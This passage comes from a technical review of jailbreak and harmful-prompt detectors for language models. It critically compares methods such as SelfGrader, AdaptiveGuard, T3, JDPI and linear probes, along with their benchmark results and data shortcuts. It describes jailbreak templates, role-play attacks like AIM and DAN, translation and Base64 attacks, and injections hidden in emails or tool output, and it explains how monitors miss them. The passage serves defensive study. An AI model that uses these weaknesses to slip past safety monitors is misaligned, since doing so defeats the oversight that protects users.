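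The jailbreaks for most models also shared a single template, which combined an unrestricted persona, random colour names, instructions to reply in code and a ban on common refusal words. Such instructions could make a reply less predictable even when the question is harmless. On the DeepSeek model, the middle half of the jailbreaks all scored 0.81, which suggests that the template largely determined the first ten tokens.

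A larger test used 600 prompts based on XSTest. SENTRY's F1 for detecting successful jailbreaks was 0.81 on Llama-3-8B and 0.80 on Mistral, while a small version of Llama Guard scored 0.54 and 0.25. However, Llama Guard was given only the first ten tokens of each reply, and Rubenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that it needs much more text. On Vicuna, SENTRY scored higher than Llama Guard in the larger test (0.59 to 0.51) but lower in the smaller one (0.45 to 0.88).

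The importance weights helped on some models, raising F1 on Llama-3-8B from 0.69 to 0.84 in the smaller test, but made no difference on Llama-2.

SENTRY sets its threshold at the third quartile of scores for harmless prompts. This requires no attack examples, but it flags a quarter of those harmless prompts. That may be acceptable if a flag only triggers another check, but not if it blocks the user.

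### Number tokens as a safety rating

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses logits to judge the prompt instead of measuring uncertainty about the reply. It places the user's prompt inside an instruction to rate how malicious the prompt is, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The protected model normally does the rating. The method reads the logits of the number tokens, converts them to probabilities, keeps the 20 highest and calculates the average rating.

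A second instruction requests a rating of how benign the prompt is. If the average ratings are $s^{+}$ for malicious and $s^{-}$ for benign, the final score is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\, s^{+} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(100 - s^{-})$$

A prompt rated 70 for malicious and 20 for benign scores 75. SelfGrader blocks prompts that score above 50.

Both instructions include example questions with ratings, which GPT-5 generated and the researchers checked. SelfGrader therefore needs a written policy and labelled examples, but no training. It makes no use of how unusual a prompt is.

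Zhang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B with six kinds of attack and four sets of harmless prompts, including coding tasks and the alarming-sounding requests of OR-Bench:

| Guardrail | Attacks let through | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.0% | – |
| Llama Guard, applied to prompts | 70.0% | 9.2% | 1.4% |
| GradSafe | 62.8% | 9.8% | 0.9% |
| GuardReasoner, applied to prompts | 24.1% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
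| Gradient Cuff | 7.7% | 2.4% | 25.2% |
| SelfGrader | 2.5% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

SelfGrader let through the fewest attacks without flagging many harmless prompts. It let through at most 11.7% of attacks, on the Bengali set, and flagged at most 6.3% of harmless prompts, on OR-Bench. It took 0.77 seconds per prompt, compared with 3.2 for GradSafe and 39.8 for Gradient Cuff. The competitors' settings may have affected the comparison, since Gradient Cuff flagged 24.1% of the AlpacaEval instructions here but only 8.3% in the earlier comparison by Wang and colleagues.

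SelfGrader's results depended on the model doing the rating. On Vicuna-13B, it let through 18.5% of attacks on average and 55.2% of handwritten jailbreaks. Vicuna has single tokens only for the numbers 0 to 9, so its rating scale was also coarser. With two Qwen models, SelfGrader made no errors on more than 2,200 attack prompts and 2,100 harmless ones. That result deserves an independent check, since benchmarks of this size usually contain some questionable labels.

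The meaning of the ratings depends on the instructions and examples. Without the examples, SelfGrader let through 70% of attacks on Llama-3-8B. With only the malicious rating, it flagged 77% of harmless coding tasks. With only the benign rating, it let through an average of 75% of attacks based on the paper's results for the six attacks, though the paper's summary gives 48%.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed SelfGrader's policy to forbid medical questions and added matching examples. The share of questions blocked from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 0.4% to 94.3%, while false alarms on ordinary instructions stayed at 1.4%. The questions were no more unusual than before, so SelfGrader was following the policy rather than detecting novelty.

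The paper also proves a bound on the difference between a rating and the correct rating under the policy. With enough suitable examples, the difference is probably at most

$$\Gamma = \xi_{\text{lab}} + \xi_{\text{ord}} + (Q - 1)(\varepsilon + \epsilon_{\text{LM}})$$

The first two terms cover mistakes in the examples' ratings and in how the model uses the scale. $Q$ is the number of points on the scale, $\varepsilon$ is the error in inferring the policy from the examples, and $\epsilon_{\text{LM}}$ is the model's remaining error. With 101 points, if $\varepsilon$ and $\epsilon_{\text{LM}}$ add up to 0.5, the bound is at least 50, which is too loose to guarantee that the ratings separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. The theorem therefore guarantees good ratings only if the model already judges prompts well.

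SelfGrader resisted attackers who adjusted their prompts fairly well. TAP, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, got 20% of its attempts past the monitor and produced harmful answers in 6%. Another attack searched for a suffix that would make the model output "0", and none of its prompts evaded the monitor. But SelfGrader's final score combines many number tokens and two ratings, so a suffix optimised against that score would be a harder test.

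### Energy compared with other OOD scores

AdaptiveGuard provides the most direct test of the energy score on harmful prompts. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, to classify 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts in plain English. They gave equal weight to the classification loss and the energy-margin loss, which used 17,176 jailbreaks as training outliers.

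They then compared four scores on the trained model:

- The Mahalanobis distance from the average features of the safe or unsafe training prompts, whichever is closer.
- The energy of the two logits.
- The ratio of the input's probability under the model to its probability under a background model.
- The disagreement between several models, or between several runs of one model with random changes.

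The test set contained 1,050 jailbreaks, 105 of each of ten types, and 954 plain prompts that counted as in-distribution. The researchers tried thresholds at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the training scores. The Mahalanobis distance did best, with an F1 of 96.1%, precision of 96.8% and recall of 95.5% at the 99th percentile. The paper plots the other results without exact figures, and reports only that energy and the likelihood ratio had lower F1 scores at every threshold.

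Energy performed worse than the Mahalanobis distance even though the training loss was designed to separate jailbreaks by their energy, possibly because the loss also changed the model's features, which contain more information than two logits. The Mahalanobis distance may therefore have benefited from the training jailbreaks too, so its success is not evidence of how well a detector would perform if it had seen no attacks.

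The precision implies about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the plain prompts, even though only 1% of the training prompts exceeded the threshold. When a threshold is set on training data, the false alarm rate on that data can understate the rate on new prompts, even ones from the same collection.

The 96.1% measures how well the detector recognises jailbreaks, not harmful prompts in general. Of the 954 in-distribution prompts, 640 were unsafe, and flagging one of them as OOD counted as an error. The guard model had to catch these unsafe prompts with its ordinary verdict.

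Prompt length may explain part of the result. Yang and colleagues limited the training prompts to fewer than 100 characters, to match the questions Transurban's customers usually ask. Many role-play jailbreaks run to several paragraphs, so a rule that flags every long prompt might have caught many of the attacks. Comparing AdaptiveGuard with such a rule, or testing it on long but harmless complaints about toll invoices, would show how much it has learned beyond prompt length.

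AIM and DAN, two of the attacks in the test, are well-known role-play templates. If the 17,176 training jailbreaks included similar templates, these attacks were not really new to the detector.

The test also had no harmless OOD prompts, so the detector could flag every unusual input without producing a false positive. The results cannot show how it would handle a recipe request, a harmless Base64 string or a customer who writes in another language.

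### Retraining after a detection

Yang and colleagues also retrain the guard model on the prompts that the detector flags, so it can learn to block a new jailbreak before anyone identifies it by hand. Retraining is a good use for an imperfect detector because people often copy a successful jailbreak and change only the request inside it.

To test this, they took the 992 jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged. They set aside 50 of each type for testing and used the rest, one at a time, to update the guard model. The updates used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

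AdaptiveGuard needed a median of 2 updates (range 2 to 38) to reach its best blocking rate for an attack, while Llama Guard needed 4 (range 4 to 44). The median blocking rate after all the updates was 100%. On the original plain prompts, AdaptiveGuard then had a median F1 of 85%, compared with 80% for the larger Llama Guard. Updating all of AdaptiveGuard's parameters instead of using LoRA lowered its F1 to 80%.

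Checking a prompt took 0.01 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the larger Llama Guard, and each update took 0.6 seconds. A company could therefore run and update such a model with little compute.

In a more realistic version, the researchers updated one model on all ten attacks in sequence. It blocked every test prompt from each attack. When they stopped updating on an attack after the model reached 95%, it blocked 98% on average, with lower rates for Base64 (86%) and Zulu (92%). However, they tested each attack after its updates, so these figures do not measure whether the model still blocked the earlier attacks at the end.

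The quick learning is plausible because prompts of the same type share a format. Two examples may be enough to recognise a template, but an attack that uses different wording each time would probably take longer to learn.

The experiment also left out the detector's mistakes. All 992 prompts used for updating and testing were real attacks, and the model learned to classify each of them as unsafe. In deployment, the detector would also flag unusual harmless prompts, and the guard model would learn to block those too unless someone checked them first. For example, the Zulu attack consists of harmful requests translated into Zulu. A guard model could block nearly all of them by learning that Zulu is unsafe, and the test had no harmless Zulu prompts to detect this error.

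## Detectors trained only on safe prompts

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly and colleagues propose T3, a method that learns from no jailbreaks, unlike AdaptiveGuard's detector, which learned from more than 17,000. On a conference poster, they sum up the test T3 applies to each prompt as "Does this still look like typical safe usage?"

### How T3 works

T3 adapts an image detector that Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues introduced in *Forte* (2024). T3's safe data are about 40,000 examples from public collections of instructions for language models, such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. Three text encoders each turn every example into an embedding.

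T3 then draws a ball around each prompt. The ball around a reference prompt reaches as far as its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts. The ball around a new prompt reaches as far as its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts in the same test batch. T3 calculates four measures with each encoder, and low values suggest an unusual prompt:

| Measure | What it records | Depends on the rest of the batch |
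|---|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the new prompt is inside any reference prompt's ball | No |
| Density | The share of reference balls that contain the new prompt, divided by $k$ | No |
| Recall | The share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's ball | Yes |
| Coverage | Whether the new prompt's ball contains any reference prompt | Yes |

Precision is 1 whenever density is above zero, and coverage is 1 whenever recall is above zero. The four measures are therefore just density and recall, plus an indicator of whether each is zero.

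Three encoders give 12 numbers per prompt. To learn which values are normal, T3 splits the safe prompts in half and calculates the measures for one half with the other half as the reference. It then fits a density model to the results. One version uses a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a set of bell-shaped clusters, and the other uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the data. T3 flags a new prompt if its 12 numbers fit the model poorly.

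### What the theorems establish

If the new prompts come from the same distribution as the safe ones, the measures have predictable averages. For example, average recall is $k/n$ for a batch of $n$ new prompts. One reference prompt and the other $n - 1$ new prompts can be ranked by their distance from a given new prompt. The reference prompt is equally likely to take any of the $n$ places, so its chance of being among the nearest $k$ is $k/n$.

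Ganguly and colleagues prove that some of these averages change when the distributions differ, given large samples and fairly mild conditions. If 30% of harmful prompts lie where safe prompts never occur, their average precision approaches 70%. If harmful and safe prompts occupy the same region in different proportions, average coverage is lower than if the distributions matched. The earlier proof for Forte covered only bell-shaped distributions with the same spread and well-separated centres.

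These theorems are about populations. If a batch of prompts differs from the safe data, the difference can be detected when the batch is large enough, but detecting it does not show whether any one prompt is harmful. When average precision is 70%, most of the harmful prompts have the same precision as safe ones. Two populations can differ clearly even when half of the harmful prompts are ordinary questions, as in the earlier example with four kinds of prompt. The theorems also apply to any difference, including a harmless change of subject.

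### What the reported FPR95 counts

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as a share of safe prompts, but the figures they report do not fit that definition. In one test with 1,500 safe and 600 harmful prompts, T3's FPR95 was 22.17%. That is 133 out of 600, and no whole number out of 1,500 gives 22.17%. In another test with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts, the FPR95 was 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46.

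The F1 scores also suggest that safe prompts were the positive class. In the first test, several poor detectors had a best F1 of 0.833. A detector that labels every prompt positive gets this score if the 1,500 safe prompts are the positives. If the 600 harmful prompts were the positives, the same detector would get 0.444.

The reported FPR95 therefore appears to be the share of harmful prompts that a detector misses when it flags 5% of safe ones. If so, the paper's claim of up to 40 times fewer false positives means up to 40 times fewer missed harmful prompts.

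### Results on comments and requests

The table gives the range across T3's two versions. The last column gives the highest AUROC among the guard models and commercial moderation services in the same comparison. The first six benchmarks contain toxic or hateful text, much of it from social media and comment sections, and the other six mostly contain harmful requests to a language model.

| Benchmark | T3: AUROC | T3: harmful texts missed | Best other safety tool: AUROC |
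|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 2.0–2.5% | 0.92 |
| Davidson | 0.99 | 3.5–3.7% | 0.98 |
| HatEval | 0.98–0.99 | 4.1–4.5% | 0.94 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.93–0.97 | 16.7–18.1% | 0.94 |
| Civil Comments | 0.92–0.97 | 17.2–20.8% | 0.97 |
| HASOC | 0.92–0.96 | 18.6–20.2% | 0.95 |
| AdvBench | 0.96–0.97 | 15.8–17.3% | 0.89 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76–0.86 | 45.4–53.6% | 0.84 |
| HarmBench | 0.76–0.81 | 58.5–67.0% | 0.89 |
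| MaliciousInstruct | 0.76–0.83 | 59.0–68.0% | 0.88 |
| BeaverTails | 0.61–0.73 | 78.5–87.6% | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.58–0.68 | 81.4–87.6% | 0.84 |

T3 did very well on toxic comments, but it had a lower AUROC than an existing tool on four of the six sets of requests. On XSTest, it missed more than 80% of the unsafe prompts. That test used ordinary instructions as its safe prompts instead of XSTest's own safe questions, which sound alarming and would probably have been harder to separate from the unsafe ones.

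On OffensEval, T3 missed 2.0%, about a 26-fold improvement over Google's Perspective API, a service that rates the toxicity of comments, which missed 51.7%. Ganguly and colleagues report a 37-fold improvement over the best baseline, but they compare T3 with a guard model that missed 75.2%, even though Perspective's result is in the same table. On Civil Comments, Perspective missed 14.1%, fewer than T3.

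Several guard models have an FPR95 of 100%, which exaggerates their weakness. If a model answers only "safe" or "unsafe" and wrongly flags more than 5% of safe prompts, the only threshold that accepts 95% of safe prompts accepts every harmful prompt too. A small Llama Guard model scored by its logits instead of its verdicts missed 36% of HarmBench prompts, far fewer than T3 did.

### The over-refusal test

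For OR-Bench, the collection of harmless requests that sound toxic, Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 again on 3,500 of the benchmark's own safe prompts. They tested it on another 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones:

| Detector | AUROC | Toxic prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| T3, Gaussian mixture | 0.911 | 22.2% |
| T3, one-class SVM | 0.934 | 25.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.891 | 14.8% |
| DuoGuard | 0.931 | 43.5% |
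| PolyGuard | 0.872 | 53.2% |

This is some of the best evidence for T3, because the safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark and deal with similar subjects. A developer who collects harmless questions that sound alarming can apparently train T3 to accept most of them without accepting most toxic requests.

However, the guard models had no such training on OR-Bench. The test also doesn't show how many of these harmless prompts the general version of T3 would flag. The other results come from that version, which a developer might expect to use without collecting special examples. The paper claims a 75% reduction in over-refusals compared with older OOD methods, but the figures it relies on appear to count missed toxic prompts instead.

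The researchers also added a safety analysis written by another language model to each prompt. This lowered the AUROC of both versions to about 0.86. They suggest that the safety labels made borderline harmless prompts look more like harmful ones.

### Older OOD scores on the same task

Ganguly and colleagues also applied older OOD scores to text embeddings. The table gives AUROCs for a selection, where kNN is the distance to the nearest reference prompts and fDBD is based on the distance to a classifier's decision boundary:

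| Score | OffensEval | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| kNN | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| fDBD | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| T3, one-class SVM | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means a detector usually ranks harmful prompts as more typical than safe ones. When the Mahalanobis distance was used to compare pairs of one harmful and one safe prompt on MaliciousInstruct, the harmful prompt was closer to the centre of the safe data in 78% of pairs. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on MaliciousInstruct from 0.22 to 0.78, but lower it on OffensEval from 0.73 to 0.27.

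One possible reason is the way high-dimensional data is distributed. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that nearly all points drawn from a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions lie in a thin shell, about $\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations from the centre. Ganguly and colleagues found such a shell in the embeddings of 10,000 Alpaca instructions. If short, plain harmful requests lie closer to the centre than the shell, a distance score will rate them as more typical than most safe prompts.

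The safe data may also be partly responsible. The main text lists three sources, but the appendix adds a fourth, Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. According to the paper, even the preferred answers in that dataset contain extensive toxic content. Any detector that uses this data as a reference would classify harmful prompts that resemble it as typical.

The energy score performed close to chance on all twelve benchmarks, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59, and it missed at least 92% of harmful texts. This is weak evidence about how energy would perform in a guard model. Energy is computed from a classifier's logits, and for several other scores the researchers obtained logits by training a small classifier to separate safe text from synthetic background data. If they used the same classifier for energy, its logits had little to do with safety.

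T3's results also depend on the encoder. On OffensEval, its one-class SVM version missed 2.0% of harmful texts in the main test, but 41% and 40% in tests with larger encoders of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Because the older scores still did worse, the researchers conclude that T3's advantage comes from its method. But the size of the increase fits Le Lan and Dinh's warning that the choice of representation affects which inputs look unusual.

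### Harm, or source and style

In the toxicity tests, the safe texts were mostly instructions written for language models, while much of the harmful text came from social media and comment sections. A detector could do well just by telling tweets from instructions. Adding harmless tweets to the test would show how much of T3's success comes from this difference.

The tests on specialised subjects have a similar problem. T3 reached AUROCs above 0.99 on harmful prompts about programming and human resources, which Ganguly and colleagues take as evidence that it works across domains without retraining. But the safe prompts came from the general collection, so T3 may have detected the subject instead of the harm. The researchers' own work suggests that differences in subject are easy to detect. With mathematics problems as the reference, nearly every method could distinguish them from harmless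 texts about philosophy, literature or cooking.

T3's AUROC also stayed between 0.95 and 0.98 on toxic prompts in 14 languages. This is encouraging for catching toxic text, but the paper gives no separate false alarm rates for harmless prompts in each language. On WildGuardMix, a mixture of direct and adversarial prompts, the paper counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, even those labeled harmless, so T3 received credit for flagging harmless prompts that looked like attacks.

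Forte's results on images add to the concern. It separated MRI scans from different collections almost perfectly, even though they showed the same kind of subject. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to subtle differences in how each study acquired its images. This sensitivity is useful in a hospital, but it might make a prompt monitor respond to where a prompt came from.

Forte's AUROC on SSB-hard was 0.95, although the contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found there should limit a detector that looks only for new subjects to about 0.79. Forte must have used some other difference between the datasets. But it does not react to every change of source, since its AUROC was only 0.59 on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of pictures of the ImageNet classes.

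Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on attacks designed to look harmless. HILL rewrites harmful requests as questions from a curious student, and T3 caught 44 of 46 of these prompts, with an AUROC of 0.98. But the safe prompts came from Dolly, so T3 may have detected the HILL prompts by their phrasing rather than their harmful content. Harmless student questions with the same phrasing would be a better comparison.

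T3 failed when the researchers removed most differences in source. They used preferred answers from hh-rlhf as safe data and rejected answers as harmful data. These pairs sometimes differ by a single word, and every method had an AUROC of about 0.5. The researchers attribute the failure to toxic content in the preferred answers and conclude that T3 needs carefully chosen safe data. That is a fair explanation of this test, but it doesn't explain the difference in results between toxic comments and XSTest, since both tests used the same general collection as the reference.

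### One incoming prompt

Recall and coverage depend on a prompt's neighbours in the test batch, so neither is defined for a prompt checked on its own. T3 could drop them and use only precision and density, but in a test on four benchmarks this raised the share of harmful texts missed from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%.

The composition of the batch matters too. Suppose $k$ is 5, the batch is as large as the reference set, and a new prompt lies where harmful prompts are ten times as concentrated as safe ones. Its ball grows until it reaches the fifth nearest prompt in the batch. The number of reference prompts inside the ball then depends on how many of the batch's prompts are harmful:

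| Harmful share of the batch | Expected reference prompts in the ball |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 4.6 |

A safe prompt in an entirely safe batch would have about 5. The harmful prompt stands out when the batch contains many others like it but looks almost normal when harmful prompts are rare.

Recall and coverage in effect compare the density of safe prompts with the density of the whole batch. This brings T3 closer to the ideal ratio of harmful to safe density. But T3 gets its information about harmful prompts from the batch, so the batch must contain enough of them, though they don't need labels. The toxicity and subject benchmarks supplied up to 10,000 each.

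Ganguly and colleagues argue in the Forte paper that this is usually not a problem in practice, because real inputs are also a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. In most services, though, harmful prompts would be a small part of that mixture. A sudden increase in harmless questions about a new subject could also cause false alarms, because the balls around closely clustered prompts are small and may contain no reference prompts.

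Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, software for running language models, and checked replies every 20 tokens in batches of 32. This added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. The experiment did not measure how many harmful texts T3 would catch with the small number of neighbours it used.

### Distances to both safe and harmful prompts

The alternative is to measure how close a prompt is to known harmful prompts as well as safe ones. Qiu and Li (2026) propose one such method, JDPI, in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*. It fine-tunes a general text encoder on labelled examples so that prompts with the same label move closer together and those with different labels move apart. It then clusters the harmful and harmless examples separately and uses the centre of each cluster as a prototype.

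If $d_h$ is the distance to the nearest harmful prototype and $d_b$ the distance to the nearest harmless one, the score is

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d_h - d_b)/T}}$$

The score depends only on the difference between the two distances. A prompt at distances of 0.2 and 0.3 gets the same score as one at 0.8 and 0.9, although the second is much less like anything in the training data.

An invented example compares this approach with a simple safe-only detector. The safe-only detector flags prompts more than 0.5 from the safe data, and the two-sided detector flags those closer to harmful data:

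| Prompt | Distance to safe data | Distance to harmful data | Safe-only | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about an invoice | 0.1 | 0.8 | Accept | Accept |
| Plain harmful request | 0.3 | 0.1 | Accept | Flag |
| Birthday poem in Base64 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Flag | Accept |
| New attack in an unfamiliar format | 0.8 | 0.9 | Flag | Accept |

Neither detector can separate the poem from the new attack, because the two have the same distances. The two-sided detector catches the plain harmful request but accepts both the poem and the attack, while the safe-only detector flags both.

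Qiu and Li tested JDPI on new examples from the datasets it was trained on. Its accuracy was 94.1% on WildGuardMix, 95.2% on WildJailbreak and 80.5% on question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. On WildGuardMix, its AUROC was 0.986, while T3's was between 0.86 and 0.89 on the human-labelled part of the dataset. The two tests used different safe prompts and different definitions of harm, so this gap only roughly indicates how much training on harmful examples helps.

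The labels mattered more than the use of prototypes. JDPI's accuracy on WildGuardMix was 14.8 points lower without fine-tuning on labelled data. An ordinary classifier using the same fine-tuned embeddings reached 94.4%, slightly higher than JDPI's accuracy.

JDPI did much worse on datasets it was not trained on. Across 12 combinations of training and test datasets, its average accuracy was 71.9%, and it missed 26% of harmful examples while flagging 33% of harmless ones. That average is inflated because two of the combinations shared some prompts between training and testing. Without them, it was about 68%. On the remaining ten, JDPI's average AUROC was about 0.73, compared with 0.69 for Llama Guard on the same test sets. When JDPI was trained and tested on the same dataset, its AUROC was 0.17 to 0.31 higher than Llama Guard's.

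Harmful examples did not prevent false alarms either. One dataset included conversations that used toxic words for harmless purposes. When JDPI could read the user's earlier messages, it flagged 45% of these conversations but none of the completely harmless ones.

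## Tests on datasets and failures held out of training

JDPI did well on new examples from its training datasets and much worse on other datasets. Most published tests of prompt monitors would not reveal such a weakness, because researchers usually combine several datasets, shuffle the prompts and set aside a random share for testing. The test prompts are new to the classifier, but they come from the same datasets as the training prompts.

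If all the harmless prompts in a benchmark were office emails and all the harmful ones were role-play jailbreaks, a classifier could get a perfect score by learning to recognise email headers. A random split would not expose this because the test emails have headers too. Once deployed, the classifier would accept an email with a prompt injection hidden in it.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. The researcher trains a classifier on every dataset except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Eleven of the datasets have only malicious or only harmless prompts, so any feature that identifies one of them also predicts the label.

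The classifiers were linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's activations. Their AUROCs fell on all four models:

| Model | Random split | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Results for single datasets varied far more. The probe on Llama caught 91% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench. It caught 99% of InjecAgent's attacks, which hide instructions in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none of them.

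Some of the lost AUROC may come from how Fomin combined the results. For the figures in the right-hand column, Fomin pooled the scores from 17 separately trained probes and ranked all the prompts together (a small set of password-guessing prompts had been merged into a much larger one). A score of 0.3 may be high for one probe and low for another, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. The probes may therefore rank prompts within a dataset better than they rank the pooled prompts.

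Leaving out one dataset can also be too easy a test if a similar one remains. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and when Fomin left out both at once, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. The benchmark may also lack some shifts entirely. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly when inputs are much longer than their training inputs, which a collection of short prompts cannot reveal.

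Fomin also tested a classifier that compares a prompt's Mahalanobis distances to the average malicious and average harmless prompt. Its overall accuracy was 76%, compared with 82% for the linear probe. It raised fewer false alarms on all five harmless datasets but caught only 34% of malicious emails in one dataset, where the probe caught 71%. An email with one malicious sentence may still be close to the average harmless email.

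### Dataset shortcuts

To find out what the probes relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A probe gives each feature $j$ a weight $w_j$. Fomin measured how much of that weight remains in the worst case when one dataset is missing from training:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

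Here $w_j^{(-i)}$ is the feature's weight when dataset $i$ is left out of training. If a weight of 2 drops to 0.4 when one dataset is left out, $r_j$ is at most 0.2. Fomin calls a feature a dataset shortcut if $r_j$ is below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The Llama figure rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off goes from 0.3 to 0.7.

The activations contain enough information for such shortcuts. A classifier trained on the same kind of features identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. OOD detectors that compute distances from these activations may also measure a prompt's source instead of its harmfulness.

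However, the shortcuts do not explain the drop in AUROC. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features on Llama, the average AUROC on the mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Some of the 14 may be genuine signs of attack. Six of them depended on Mosscap, the main source of password-extraction attempts, and a feature that detects such attempts would lose weight without Mosscap even if it worked perfectly.

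Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, also failed to close the gap. One removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source dataset. This lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The difference suggests that information about source and harm partly overlaps.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added an instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify the message, then read the activations at the end of the instruction. This slightly raised the average AUROC on datasets left out of training, by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. Asking Llama to label the message "A" or "B", without explaining the labels, worked almost as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". The instruction seems to make the model's activations easier to classify without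 telling the model what counts as harm.

### What probes learn from a narrow dataset

The drops can be much larger when the training data come from only two datasets. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate the harmless instructions in Alpaca from one set of harmful prompts. They then tested the probes on three new datasets. The table gives accuracy for two of the seven models:

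| Model and harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

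Every probe exceeded 98% accuracy on familiar data. The paper puts the drops on new data at 15 to 99 points, though some on Dolly were only 4 points. An accuracy of 0.4% on AdvBench means the probe classified nearly every harmful request as harmless. One possible reason is grammatical form. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench, like Alpaca, consists mostly of instructions, so a probe that had learned to flag questions would classify AdvBench requests as harmless.

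Further experiments support this kind of explanation. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on familiar data, so scoring well on that data did not require understanding the text.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the test prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. After GPT-4o also changed the sentence structure, the probes flagged at most 17%. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned the typical phrasing of harmful prompts. The probes also responded to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest.

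The word-replacement test is limited because GPT-4o was instructed to choose similar-sounding words. This can produce nonsense such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", and a probe's response to nonsense is weak evidence of how it responds to ordinary questions. The rephrased versions may also have been more like Alpaca. Still, when the researchers asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of them correctly. The models could therefore recognise the harm, but the probes did not make good use of that ability.

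Better training data can reduce the problem. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. The probes learned more than vocabulary. On kinds of XSTest prompt left out of training, their AUROCs were 0.15 to 0.20 higher than those of a classifier that saw only the text. On prompts from other collections, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes still mistook harmless requests that sound harmful for harmful ones, flagging 29% to 42% of those in OR-Bench.

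*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports a test of this confusion with 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have similar phrasing, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. Probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on broad test data but between 0.70 and 0.86 on the pairs. With their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

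These probes flagged too many harmless requests, unlike those of Wang and colleagues, which missed too many harmful ones. The choice of classifier partly determines which error occurs. When Schwarz trained three other types of classifier on the same activations, they blocked fewer harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Training on matched pairs restored much of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the three models tested, so the activations contained the information needed to do it.

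### Attacks missing from the reference set

A detector that compares prompts with reference examples depends similarly on data. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on twelve families of jailbreak. All four use a model's internals, and one of them, the layer-by-layer method Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples.

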